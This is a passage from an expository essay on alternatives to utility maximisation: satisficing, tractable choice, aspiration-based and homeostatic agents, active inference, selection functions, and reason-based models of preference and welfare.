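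A defender of utility can point out that the worst-case calculation is still an expected utility, in which each history that stops has the same utility as the worst complete history that could continue it. But this covers only some of the evaluations that are possible if we interpret stopping as death. For example, it excludes an agent that regards death as worse than any way of continuing.

Wyeth and Hutter also require utility functions to be continuous, because otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose pressing a button for the first time on day t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it gives 0. The agent should press it eventually, but would always do better to wait one more day. This gives Kosoy's doubts some support, although Demski's own button doesn't have this problem, since pressing it on any day gives the highest possible utility. Worst-case values also have a computational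 advantage, since a program can approximate them ever more closely from below for suitable continuous utility functions. This isn't generally possible for ordinary expected reward when rewards can be negative and histories can end. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, however, that not knowing what comes next is not in itself a reason to assume the worst.

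## Can an agent pursue goals without maximising anything?

Wyeth and Hutter's button is worth 1 − 1/t if pressed on day t, so an agent that insists on the best day will wait forever, but one that is content with 0.99 can press it on day 100. Herbert Simon called the second way of choosing satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer sets an aspiration level and takes the first option she finds that reaches it.

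### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people in complex situations perform the calculations that maximising would require. He suggested that they often just sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. A chess player, for example, can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position however her opponent replies. Once she has found one, she doesn't need to know how good the other moves are. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. The next sixteen moves could have gone in about 10²⁴ ways, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

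Satisficing saves effort because we can check whether an option is good enough by looking at that option alone. To check that it is the best, we have to compare it with all the others. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) adds that several people or processors could therefore inspect different options at the same time without comparing results.

An obvious objection is that a woman who will sell her house for $15,000 would still rather get $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, so she only has to decide whether to take $16,000 now, not choose between the two. Her aspiration level can also change with experience. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) states that it may rise after several attractive offers that fall just short of it, and drop after a run of low ones.

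A maximiser might also lower her price over time. Suppose the woman will receive three offers, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must take the last if she refuses the others. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so she should accept the second only if it is higher. The last two offers together are then worth ½ × $15,000 + ½ × $17,500 = $16,250, so she should accept the first only if it exceeds $16,250. But to calculate these prices, she must know how many offers will come and how high they are likely to be. A satisficer can adjust her price as offers arrive, and may not lose much by doing so. Giarlotta and Petralia cite experiments in which poorly informed people did almost as well as they would have by maximising utility.

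We can describe a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level as maximising a utility function that is 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for the rest. This description correctly predicts that she will accept a satisfactory option, but it doesn't predict which one, since that depends on the order in which she finds them.

### When maximising takes too long

Simon based his claim that maximising is too hard mainly on everyday experience. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, turns the claim into a theorem about an agent who makes many decisions at once. Each extra decision between two options doubles the number of combinations the agent would have to compare. The agent's way of choosing is tractable if some algorithm can carry it out in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the description of the options.

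The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture which implies that for some problems it is easy to check a solution but there is no quick general method of finding one. It also assumes that the decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who doesn't care which asset her income comes from. Under these assumptions, maximising expected utility is tractable only if the utility function is a sum with one term for each decision:

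u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)

Someone with such a utility function can make each decision separately. For other utility functions, the decisions interact. In one of Camara's examples, a shopper can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. Suppose that each of fifty growers offers her a choice between two boxes, which deliver fruit on different days. On any given day, only two of the growers can deliver, and each does so only if she has picked his box for that day. She wants fruit on as many days as possible, but every choice helps on some days and hurts on others. Finding the best combination of boxes is a version of MAX 2-SAT, a problem that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time if P ≠ NP.

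The theorem implies that an investor whose utility depends only on her total income can tractably maximise its expected value only if the function is a straight line, which makes her neutral about risk. The trader whose utility was the square root of her total earnings could not do this over many simultaneous investments. Camara also uses a stronger conjecture to prove a version of the theorem for decisions that are not interchangeable. This version allows some decisions to interact, but not too many. For example, whether a person needs sunscreen and whether she needs a winter coat may both depend on where she lives, so she can plan her purchases for each possible location and then choose the location.

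Someone with a more complicated goal may do better if she stops trying to maximise any utility function. In the fruit example, the shopper could toss a coin for each grower. Each of the two growers who matter on a given day then has a 50% chance of delivering, so she gets fruit on 75% of days on average, however complicated the schedules are. Camara proves that for many goals, some tractable methods guarantee a substantial fraction of the best possible result, but tractable methods that maximise the expected value of a continuous utility function can't guarantee any fixed fraction.

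Satisficing can still be as hard as maximising if the aspiration level is high. Suppose the shopper could quickly find boxes that give her fruit on any number of days she names, whenever such boxes exist. She could then find the maximum by asking for one more day each time until she failed. Satisficing helps only because she may settle for a lower aspiration level.

Camara argues in *Tractable Choice* (2023) that the theorem applies to people as well as computers, since it requires only that people can't efficiently solve problems that are thought to be fundamentally hard. One objection is that computer scientists judge a method by its slowest cases, which may be rare. If a method finds the best option within a minute in 99% of cases and takes a year in the rest, we could stop after a minute and pick something reasonable. Camara agrees that this is sensible, but points out that it gives up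 maximisation in 1% of cases, whereas standard definitions of rationality require the best choice every time.

A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns how the time required grows with the number of decisions. It implies nothing about any single set of options, because an algorithm could have memorised the answer for that set. It also doesn't show what people do when they can't maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite it as one of several results that make maximisation an implausible model of people, and say research suggests that people use a variety of heuristics instead.

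### Aiming for a range

For Simon, satisficing was a way to save effort. Some researchers in AI safety have a different reason to avoid maximising, which is that an agent may achieve a very high score in extreme or unintended ways. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, therefore design agents that aim for a range of results. The designer chooses some quantities to keep track of, such as the number of apples bought and their cost, and specifies a set of acceptable values called the aspiration set. The set must be convex, so that any average of acceptable values is acceptable too. A policy fulfils the aspiration if the expected totals of the quantities lie in this set:

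E[total] ∈ aspiration set

For example, one could ask an agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. It would have no reason to buy an eleventh piece or to haggle for a price below €1.

After each step, the agent works out what it should aim for next. Suppose it visits two stalls, can buy 0, 4 or 8 apples at each, and aims for an expected total of 10. If it buys 4 at the first stall, it can still reach that target by aiming for an expected 6 at the second. It may consider any purchase there, as long as it balances that purchase with another to give an expected 6. If it considers buying 4, it can toss a coin to choose between 4 and 8. If it considers buying none, it can buy none with probability ¼ and 8 with probability ¾, since ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 8 = 6.

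Dima and colleagues use this freedom to make the agent more cautious. It can prefer actions that resemble what people usually do, or avoid situations in which a malfunction would make the future very unpredictable. They also suggest that it choose at random among adequate actions, because a random action is unlikely to be unusually harmful. A related design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best few per cent of a given range of actions.

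These aspirations, like the nurse's goal of a minimum average amount of rest, can make a lottery preferable to each of its prizes, so no utility function over totals can represent them. Buying no apples for certain is unacceptable, as is buying 20 for certain, but an even chance of 0 or 20 is acceptable because its expected total is 10.

This also shows a weakness of the proposal, because a cook who needs ten apples has little use for an agent that always brings either none or twenty. Dima and colleagues suggest adding a requirement that the total not vary much. A defender of utility functions could instead propose one that peaks at ten and falls as the total moves away from it. That would rule out the gamble, but the agent would again be a maximiser, and might go to great lengths to raise its chance of getting exactly ten from 99% to 99.9%.

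Another way to relate aspirations to utility is to have an agent maximise its chance of exceeding a target. *Utility-Probability Duality* shows that this leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility if we set the target correctly for each lottery. Suppose a lottery is equally likely to pay any amount between $0 and $100, and the utility of x dollars is √(x/100). Its expected utility is ⅔. If we set the target at about $33, the chance of exceeding it is also ⅔. But the agent still maximises something, and we have to calculate the expected utility to find the target, so this doesn't save any effort.

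Aspiration-based agents still have to do some of the same calculations as maximisers. To find out which totals are within reach, an agent that tracks a single quantity calculates the policies that would make it as low and as high as possible, even though it may follow neither. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, but that number can be very large. Dima and colleagues tested their method for several quantities in small random environments and found that the number of such policies they had to calculate grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. These experiments measured how much calculation the method needs, and whether the agents would be safer remains to be tested. The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and never returns to an earlier state.

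### Keeping close to a set point

Animals have many goals for which more isn't always better. A body temperature of 37 °C is healthy, and 47 °C is fatal. In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a model of such homeostatic goals. The animal's internal state H includes variables such as temperature and blood sugar, and its drive D(H) measures how far they are from their set points. The reward at each step is the reduction in drive:

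r = D(H before) − D(H after)

Treating drive as the square of the distance explains why food is more rewarding to a hungry animal. If an animal is five units short of a nutrient, a meal that supplies one unit reduces its drive from 25 to 16, a reward of 9. If the animal is only one unit short, the same meal gives a reward of 1.

When we add up these rewards without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel:

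Total reward = D(H at the start) − D(H at the end)

Suppose drive is the distance from 37 °C, and an animal starts at 35 °C. If it warms up directly, its reward is 2. If it first cools to 33 °C and then warms to 37 °C, its rewards are −2 and 4, which also add up to 2. The animal can't gain by making itself cold to enjoy warming up, which is sensible. But it also has no reason to avoid getting dangerously cold on the way, as long as it survives and ends up warm.

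Discounting changes this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is still worth 2, but the detour is worth −2 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.6. In general, if D₀ is the distance at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later distances, the discounted total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Maximising it is therefore the same as minimising the discounted sum of later distances, so we can rewrite this goal as utility maximisation, with utility equal to minus the distance. Rewriting it this way can make us overlook how much the goal differs from wanting as much as possible of something, because an animal at its set point gains nothing from more food or warmth. But the animal would still have a reason to guard against every small risk of a future shortage, so a homeostatic goal is less of a safeguard against extreme behaviour than it may appear.

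Bodily need can't explain all of an animal's motivation either. Wyvell's rats on amphetamine worked much harder for sugar whenever the cue was on, although their need for sugar could hardly have changed that quickly.

A thermostat can keep a room near a set temperature without maximising anything. It might switch the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, without comparing these actions with any others. But this works only in the right surroundings. If the thermostat were connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, as Levine imagines, it would cool the room further whenever the room got colder. A person would notice the problem and change what she does.

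To keep succeeding after many changes of this kind, an agent needs to know how its environment works. Levine reports that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this claim for a class of one-step decisions. If an agent's results stay close to the best possible whenever someone alters part of its environment, we can infer an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. In 2025, Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a similar result for agents that can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals. Neither result requires the agent to be a perfect maximiser, and the later one applies even to agents that usually fail. This suggests that pursuing a goal flexibly depends more on understanding the environment than on always finding the best action.

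### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes a goal as a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. The target distribution g gives a high probability to observations the agent wants. In Levine's example, a creature whose target puts nearly all the probability on a body temperature of 37 °C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), which is small if g(x) is close to 1 and grows without limit as g(x) approaches 0. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

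F = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first sum is the expected surprise of the creature's future observations. The second is the information the creature expects to gain from them about the hidden state of the world, z. For example, a thermometer reading x gives the creature information about whether it has a fever.

If we leave out the information term, this is just utility maximisation in a different notation. Minimising the expected surprise is the same as maximising the expected value of

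u = Σ log g(xₜ),

the summed logarithm of the target probabilities. The translation also works in the other direction. We can turn any bounded utility function over observations into a target distribution by making g(x) proportional to exp(u(x)).

The information term makes a real difference, however. Suppose a woman is choosing where to have lunch, and her target distribution gives a probability of 0.7 to a pleasant meal and 0.3 to an unpleasant one. In utilities, these are about −0.36 and −1.20. She has three options:

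- The old favourite is always pleasant.
- The second café is pleasant on 80% of visits, and she knows that the rest is pure chance.
- The new café has a 70% chance of being always pleasant, and is otherwise always unpleasant.

| Café | Expected surprise | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Second café | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| New café | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |

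A utility maximiser having her last meal in town would go to her old favourite, because she could never use what she learned at the new café. An active inference agent would try the new café. Levine explains that a maximiser values information only for what it helps her achieve later, which may take a great deal of planning to work out. An active inference agent avoids this planning by valuing information directly, and this shortcut takes less computation but leads to the wrong choice on the last day in town.

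The example also shows that we can't rewrite the full theory as expected utility over observations. The new café is a lottery between a pleasant meal and an unpleasant one, and the agent prefers it to getting either for certain because a 70% chance of a pleasant meal matches the target exactly. This fits Dima and colleagues' description of the goal of active inference as producing a particular distribution of observations. A defender of the theory can reply that someone who really wants a pleasant meal should have a sharper target. With a target probability of 0.99, the old favourite scores about 0.01 and the new café 0.78, so the agent sensibly chooses the old favourite. A defender of utility can include the agent's beliefs in the description of outcomes and assign utility to learning. Both replies work, but the second requires a utility function that covers more than lunch.

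The best-known objection to active inference is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should stay in a dark, quiet room. According to Levine, this would follow if the agent measured surprise against its own predictions. The standard answers are that the agent measures surprise against its target, in which darkness may be improbable, and that it learns very little in a dark room.

Active inference shares some limitations of ordinary rewards. The target covers only what the agent observes, so an agent can have a goal such as keeping promises only if its observations include a record of the past. Almost any preference over observations corresponds to some target, so the theory makes no predictions until we specify one. Dima and colleagues think the range of possible goals is too wide for the formal study of many questions about aspirations.

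### Siding with the winner

The most general alternative is a selection function, which specifies only which choices are acceptable in each situation. The computer scientists Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva developed the mathematics of selection functions, which Jules Hedges and colleagues applied to decisions and games. Suppose an agent can choose from a set of moves X, and a function p gives the result p(x) of each move x. A selection function ε takes the whole function p and returns a set of acceptable moves, ε(p). For a maximiser, ε(p) contains the moves with the best results. For a satisficer, it contains every move whose result reaches the aspiration level.

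Some selection functions depend on how the move relates to its result. Three people vote for candidate A or candidate B, and the majority wins. One of them doesn't care who wins, but wants to have voted for the winner. Her selection function is

ε(p) = all votes x for which p(x) = x.

| How the other two vote | If she votes A | If she votes B | Acceptable votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for A | A wins | A wins | A |
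| One for each | A wins | B wins | A or B |
| Both for B | B wins | B wins | B |

No utility function over winners fits this. When the others both vote for A, A wins whatever she does, so such a function would make both votes equally good. We can describe her by defining utility over pairs of a vote and a winner, with 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. We then have to notice that her own vote is part of what she cares about, whereas the selection function lets us describe an election result in the ordinary way, by naming the winner.

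Keeping that description is convenient when agents with different kinds of goal interact. In an equilibrium, each person's vote is acceptable to her given how the others vote. If all three voters want to side with the winner, the only equilibria are unanimous votes for A or for B. If we instead gave each voter a utility function over winners, with each indifferent between A and B, all eight combinations of votes would be equilibria and we would miss the pressure to conform.

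Selection functions can also describe choices that depend on what else is available. Suppose a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If she is offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one, but if there is also a large one, she takes the medium one. A utility function over slices can't represent these choices, because it would have to rank the medium slice both below and above the small one. A defender of utility can again redescribe the outcome, for instance as "taking the largest slice", and say that the guest dislikes being greedy. This redescription is better than the selection function in one respect, because it explains her choices and suggests that she will also leave the most comfortable chair for someone else.

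The generality of selection functions is also their main weakness. Any rule that picks moves is a selection function, even one that picks them for no reason, so saying that an agent follows a selection function predicts no more about its behaviour than saying that some utility function fits it.

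## How can a preference be built from the reasons behind it?

If we know that the polite guest dislikes being greedy, we can predict which chair she will leave for someone else. We couldn't predict this from her ranking of slices of cake, because a ranking covers only the options already in it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept. It conveys that one option is better than another but not why, so it does little to help us predict how someone will judge something new.

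The philosopher John Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, argues that an agent could not store a ranking of everything it might care about. If 150 simple features of the world matter to a person, by his count she would have to rank about 2³⁰⁰ combinations of them, more than the number of particles in the universe. She must therefore compute her preferences from something more compact. Pollock thinks she stores a number for each feature and usually adds the numbers up. She then needs only about 300 numbers, plus a separate entry for each exception, such as ice cream eaten straight after a dill pickle. This is a kind of utility function, but it produces her preferences instead of summarising them. Other researchers have tried to compute preferences from reasons without assuming that every reason has a numerical value.

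### Weighing reasons

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, start from the properties of options. At any time, only some of these properties move the agent. They call these her motivating reasons, and we can write M for the set of them. A weighing relation ranks combinations of reasons, and it determines her preferences as follows:

x ≽ y in state M exactly when the reasons in M that are true of x rank at least as high as the reasons in M that are true of y.

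Here is an example about meals, adapted from one about cakes in Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2013). A man chooses his meals for their taste alone. After a health scare, he also cares whether they are healthy. His weighing relation is the same before and after:

{tasty, healthy} > {healthy} > {tasty} > no reasons

| Meal | What is true of it | Rank when only taste moves him | Rank when taste and health move him |
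|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | Tasty, healthy | Joint 1st | 1st |
| Lentil soup | Healthy | Joint 3rd | 2nd |
| Burger | Tasty | Joint 1st | 3rd |
| Toast | Neither | Joint 3rd | 4th |

He used to prefer the burger to the soup, and now he prefers the soup. The meals have not changed, and neither has the way he weighs taste against health.

He may simply have learned how bad burgers were for him, as a defender of fixed preferences could say, but learning doesn't explain every change of this kind. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine will move him to drink once he is inside. He doesn't expect to learn anything about wine by going in. People also switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change, which is hard to explain as learning.

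The same weighing relation can produce both selfish and unselfish preferences. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Each player adds up the payments that motivate her. Whatever the other player does, defecting is worth 1 more to her if she counts only her own payments, and cooperating is worth 1 more if she also counts the other player's. This is one way to explain how a person could have several of the rankings that Sen described.

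### What the model rules out

Dietrich and List prove that a weighing relation can represent an agent's preferences in all her possible states exactly when she satisfies two axioms. (The proof assumes that if two sets of reasons could each move her, the reasons they share could also move her on their own.) The axioms are:

- If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, she is indifferent between them.
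- If more reasons start to move her, but none of them is true of either of two options, her preference between those two stays the same.

The man therefore could not prefer the curry to the burger while he cared only about taste. His new concern for health also cannot reverse his preference for the burger over the toast, because neither is healthy.

These restrictions rule out nearly every combination of rankings. There are 75 ways to rank four meals, counting ties. Taste, health, both or neither could move the man, so he has four possible states. If his rankings in these states were unconnected, they could combine in 75⁴ ways, or about 32 million. The axioms leave only 75, because his ranking when both reasons move him determines the other three.

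Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to the axiom. A diner prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He then begins to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux, and his preference reverses, although neither place serves wine. They reply that he must have begun to care at the same time about whether the food is sophisticated. This is plausible, but if we can always add a hidden reason after the fact, no choice could violate the axiom. We need some evidence of his reasons that is independent of the choice we are trying to explain.

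The second axiom also depends on how we phrase the reasons. If the man's new reason is that a meal is unhealthy, it is true of both the burger and the toast, so the axiom then allows his preference between them to reverse. A stronger axiom would rule out this reversal by covering every new reason that is true of both options or of neither. Dietrich and List don't require it in general, because the force of one reason may depend on which others are present. For example, someone might care about taste only in meals that won't make him ill.

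If reasons don't interact in this way, we may be able to give each one a weight and add up the weights. Giving health a weight of 2 and taste a weight of 1 reproduces the man's rankings. We can say without qualification that a reason counts for or against an option only when reasons are independent like this. Philosophers call the view that reasons always work this way "atomism" and the denial of that view "holism".

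### Choices that go in a circle

The weighing relation need not be transitive. Dietrich and List imagine a buyer choosing between three cars: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. When she compares two cars, she weighs only the properties they don't share. She puts speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. She therefore chooses the Beetle over the hybrid, the hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle.

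No single ranking of the cars fits these choices, but the model can explain them because her reasons change from one pair to the next. The choices still aren't wise, since a dealer could exploit them to take money from her through a series of trades. This weighing relation would be impossible if the market also included a car with none of the three properties and cars with only one, because she would have to rank the single-property cars with all three reasons motivating her at once, and Dietrich and List require her ranking in any one state to be transitive.

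Choices can also depend on which options are available because a reason can refer to a property that an option has only in comparison with the others. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow for such "context-related" properties as well as intrinsic ones. For example, the guest might leave a slice because it is the largest on offer.

### Other things being equal

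We can also start from people's general statements about what they want. Someone looking for a flat might say she would rather have a garden than not, other things being equal. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright studied preferences of this kind in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), and the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle later used them to define goals for planning programs.

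Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, show why the qualification matters. Without it, wanting a garden means that every flat with a garden is at least as good as every flat without one. Suppose the woman also wants, in the same sense, to live near her work. Then a distant flat with a garden is at least as good as a nearby flat without one, because it has a garden, and the nearby flat is at least as good as the distant one, because it is near her work. So she must be indifferent between them. If she had ten such goals, a flat that met nine would be no better than a flat that met one, because the definition only distinguishes between flats that meet all her goals, some of them or none.

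Doyle and colleagues therefore compare only states that are otherwise alike. For a simple feature p, p is a goal if

any state in which p is true ≽ the state that differs from it only in that p is false.

This definition shows how planning programs can go wrong when they split a goal into parts. Suppose a traveller most prefers having both a flight and a hotel room, then neither, then a flight alone, then a room alone. Having both is one of her goals, but having a flight is not, and neither is having a room, because either one alone is worse for her than nothing. A program that treated the two as separate goals might buy her a flight after every hotel had sold out.

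### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network organises statements of this kind. Each feature has a table showing which value the agent prefers, other things being equal. If her preference about one feature depends on the value of another, an arrow connects them.

The woman's two wishes don't depend on each other, so her network has two features and no arrows. It ranks four possible flats as follows:

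| Flat | Better than |
|---|---|
| A: garden, near work | B, C and D |
| B: garden, far from work | D |
| C: no garden, near work | D |
| D: no garden, far from work | None |

The network leaves B and C unranked because moving from one to the other improves one feature and worsens the other, and neither statement covers such an exchange. Doyle and colleagues prove that, when goals concern separate features, one option must be at least as good as another if it meets all the same goals, and possibly more, and is otherwise the same. They also prove that for any other pair, the statements allow either option to be ranked above the other.

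A pair can therefore be unranked without there being a preferential gap. The woman may know that she would take the garden but not have mentioned it. If so, she can add that she wants a garden more than a short journey to work, which puts B above C. If she still can't choose after thinking about it, and a slightly larger garden doesn't help her decide, she probably has a gap.

Adding an arrow can remove unranked pairs. Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, and prefers white wine with fish but red wine with meat. Fish with white wine is better than fish with red, which is better than meat with red, which is better than meat with white. The dinners in each comparison differ in only one feature, and the three comparisons together rank all four dinners.

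Networks partly answer Pollock's argument for numbers, because they are compact without using them. Ten independent yes-or-no features produce 1,024 options, and ten statements cover them all. But these statements rank only about 11% of the pairs, whereas ten numbers that can be added up would rank every pair. Pollock's argument is therefore strong if an agent can compare almost every pair of options, but much weaker otherwise.

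### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Both approaches assume that we already know which properties an option has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that finding this out is often a large part of the work, because many of the concepts people use to judge options are thick, meaning they describe and evaluate at once. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, we have to work out what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action brings them closer to it. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, which they call evaluating, commensurating and deciding.

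They mention someone who can stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. We can follow her choice through the stages, with some invented details:

1. She evaluates each country separately for freedom and for security. To judge freedom, she has to imagine what would happen if she criticised the government or joined a strike. Staying comes out better for freedom, and moving comes out better for security.
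2. She tries to commensurate the two values, that is, to compare them with each other. She might conclude that security comes first as long as she can't feed her children, and so prefer to move. Or she might find no way to compare them and leave the countries unranked.
3. She decides. If she prefers to move, she plans how to do it. If she has left the countries unranked, she may reasonably choose either.

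Now suppose she concludes that she should move, but then hears of a job with a modest, steady wage in another democracy. Her ranking of the original two countries doesn't include this option, but she can still evaluate it for freedom and security. The new country is as free as her own and more secure, so she prefers it to staying without having to compare freedom with security.

To rank it against the rich autocracy, she has to commensurate again. Her earlier reason for putting security first no longer applies, because the modest wage would feed her children. If we had inferred a fixed, heavy weight on security from her earlier conclusion, we might wrongly predict that she would still choose the autocracy. A utility function could avoid this mistake by giving extra security little value once she can feed her family, but we would need to know her reason to choose that function.

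The proposal's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how commensuration works. It could use a weighted sum, a strict priority among values or a minimum for each value, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the last two as examples. Until someone specifies which method a person uses and when, the model permits almost any choice when her values conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also don't think that people go through all three stages every time. Someone may act from habit, and we may still be able to make sense of the habit in terms of her values.

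They also doubt that an observer could learn a person's evaluative concepts from her decisions alone. They suggest using language models, which have learned from human writing how people apply words such as "helpful", as one part of a more structured model of how people think.

### What a utility function would leave out

Each of these models ends in preferences that a utility function, or a set of them, can usually represent without any mention of reasons. Dietrich and List largely accept this. When they extend their theory to lotteries, they show that under suitable conditions a function W assigns a number to each combination of reasons. The agent in state M then maximises the expected value of

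u(x) = W(the reasons in M that are true of x).

Standard decision theory is the special case in which M never changes and includes enough reasons to distinguish the options. Dietrich and List also describe how to keep preferences fixed by treating the weighing relation as a preference between options as the agent perceives them. The man with the health scare would then always have preferred meals he perceived as healthy to meals he perceived only as tasty. Dietrich and List say psychology may ultimately have to decide between the two descriptions.

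I think the defender of utility is right that a utility function can represent even the car buyer's choices, if the function is allowed to depend on which two cars are on offer. But like the twitching robot's function, it doesn't help predict her next choice. The models of reasons are useful because they connect an agent's preferences in one situation with her preferences in another.

These connections allow predictions if we have some independent idea of what moves people. Suppose that at most three yes-or-no properties can move a person at once. Three such properties can form only eight combinations, so someone who ranked nine meals without ties would refute this assumption. To predict particular choices, we would also need to know which situations make which properties matter to that person.

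Successful predictions would still not show that we had found the right explanation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste. The coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, so we could predict her choice equally well by supposing that she chooses by the colour of the cup. We can test this by swapping the cups, but many properties that interest us, such as a country's freedom and poverty, are much harder to separate.

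Reasons also give us more to criticise than a ranking does. Suppose two politicians both support invading an oil-producing country. One has thought only about cheap oil, while the other has also thought about the deaths and considers the oil more important. Both rank invading above not invading, but they have made different mistakes. The first may change his mind if someone makes him understand what a war involves, whereas we would have to argue with the second about how much the deaths matter. We can draw this distinction without an experiment, but to apply it to a real politician we need to know what moved him, and he may give respectable reasons that had nothing to do with his decision.

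The predictive gains are still largely untested. Dietrich and List argue that their model is falsifiable, but they don't compare it empirically with its rivals. Doyle and colleagues prove results about a logic, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their three stages as a proposal for further research. Preference reversals fit the idea that a question can change which features of a bet motivate people, but they don't show that a stable weighing relation lies behind the answers. A more direct test would be to ask people to rank meals, draw their attention to health, and ask them to rank the meals again. If many of them then reversed their ranking of two meals they considered equally unhealthy, Dietrich and List would have to find another reason that had begun to motivate them, or give up the second axiom.

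## How can people express what benefits them other than through their choices?

If a reminder about health can reverse someone's ranking of two meals, her choice on a particular day may not show which meal would be better for her. Economists and designers of online services still often infer a person's preferences from her choices and count her as better off when she gets what she prefers. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences.

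In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) acknowledges that using people's choices to infer what benefits them has advantages. Choices reflect what people know about their own circumstances and show what they do when their aims compete. People who can't easily describe their feelings can still choose, and choices leave records, such as receipts, that others can check. Using choices also seems to avoid paternalism, because an official who ignores what people choose has to rely on her own view of what is good for them.

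Paul Samuelson, who introduced revealed preference in 1938, did not intend it to show what benefits people. Edelman quotes his warning that nothing in his paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", except by revealing confusion in the traditional theory. One difficulty is that people's choices show only how they rank the options available to them. Suppose employers in a woman's town stop advertising jobs in the newspaper and use a social network instead. If she joins the network, her choice shows at most that joining is better for her than staying out. She might have been better off when nobody used it, but she can no longer choose that. People also sometimes knowingly choose against their own interests, as in Sen's examples of commitment.

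### Correcting people's mistakes

Another difficulty is that the value people put on something can depend on how they are asked. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Everyone would leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who were choosing and $7.12 for those who were selling. The way the question is put is a poor reason to value a mug twice as highly, but this doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

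Many economists respond by trying to work out what people would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Cass Sunstein aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They regard a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this approach preference purification, a term they take from Hausman.

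Purification is sometimes straightforward. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, she has presumably made a mistake. But there is no similar standard for deciding what a mug is worth to someone. Infante and colleagues argue that in such cases economists imagine a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists don't explain how this agent reasons, or why correct reasoning would always produce a complete ranking that doesn't depend on the context. If someone has a preferential gap between an apple and a chocolate bar, she can choose the apple one day and the chocolate another without making any mistake.

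Sugden (2015) asks whether psychology could provide the missing explanation in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*. In one experiment he discusses, workers choosing a snack to be delivered a week later were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they were hungry when they chose, even when the delivery time was the same. A hungry person pays more attention to how filling a chocolate bar is, and less to how healthy an apple is. To identify her true preference, we would have to say how much attention each feature deserves. We can't give every feature equal attention, because it isn't clear whether health and slimness count as one feature or two. And we can't define the right amount as whatever leads to her true preference, because that would be circular.

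Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without any inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and regrets his occasional sugar binges, it seems safe to say that he would really prefer fruit to cake. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) responded by adding that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. When he sees the cake in a cafeteria, he thinks this is a good occasion for it, but when he looks in the mirror, he disagrees. Hausman's argument requires Joe's judgement in front of the mirror to be the right one. Infante and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

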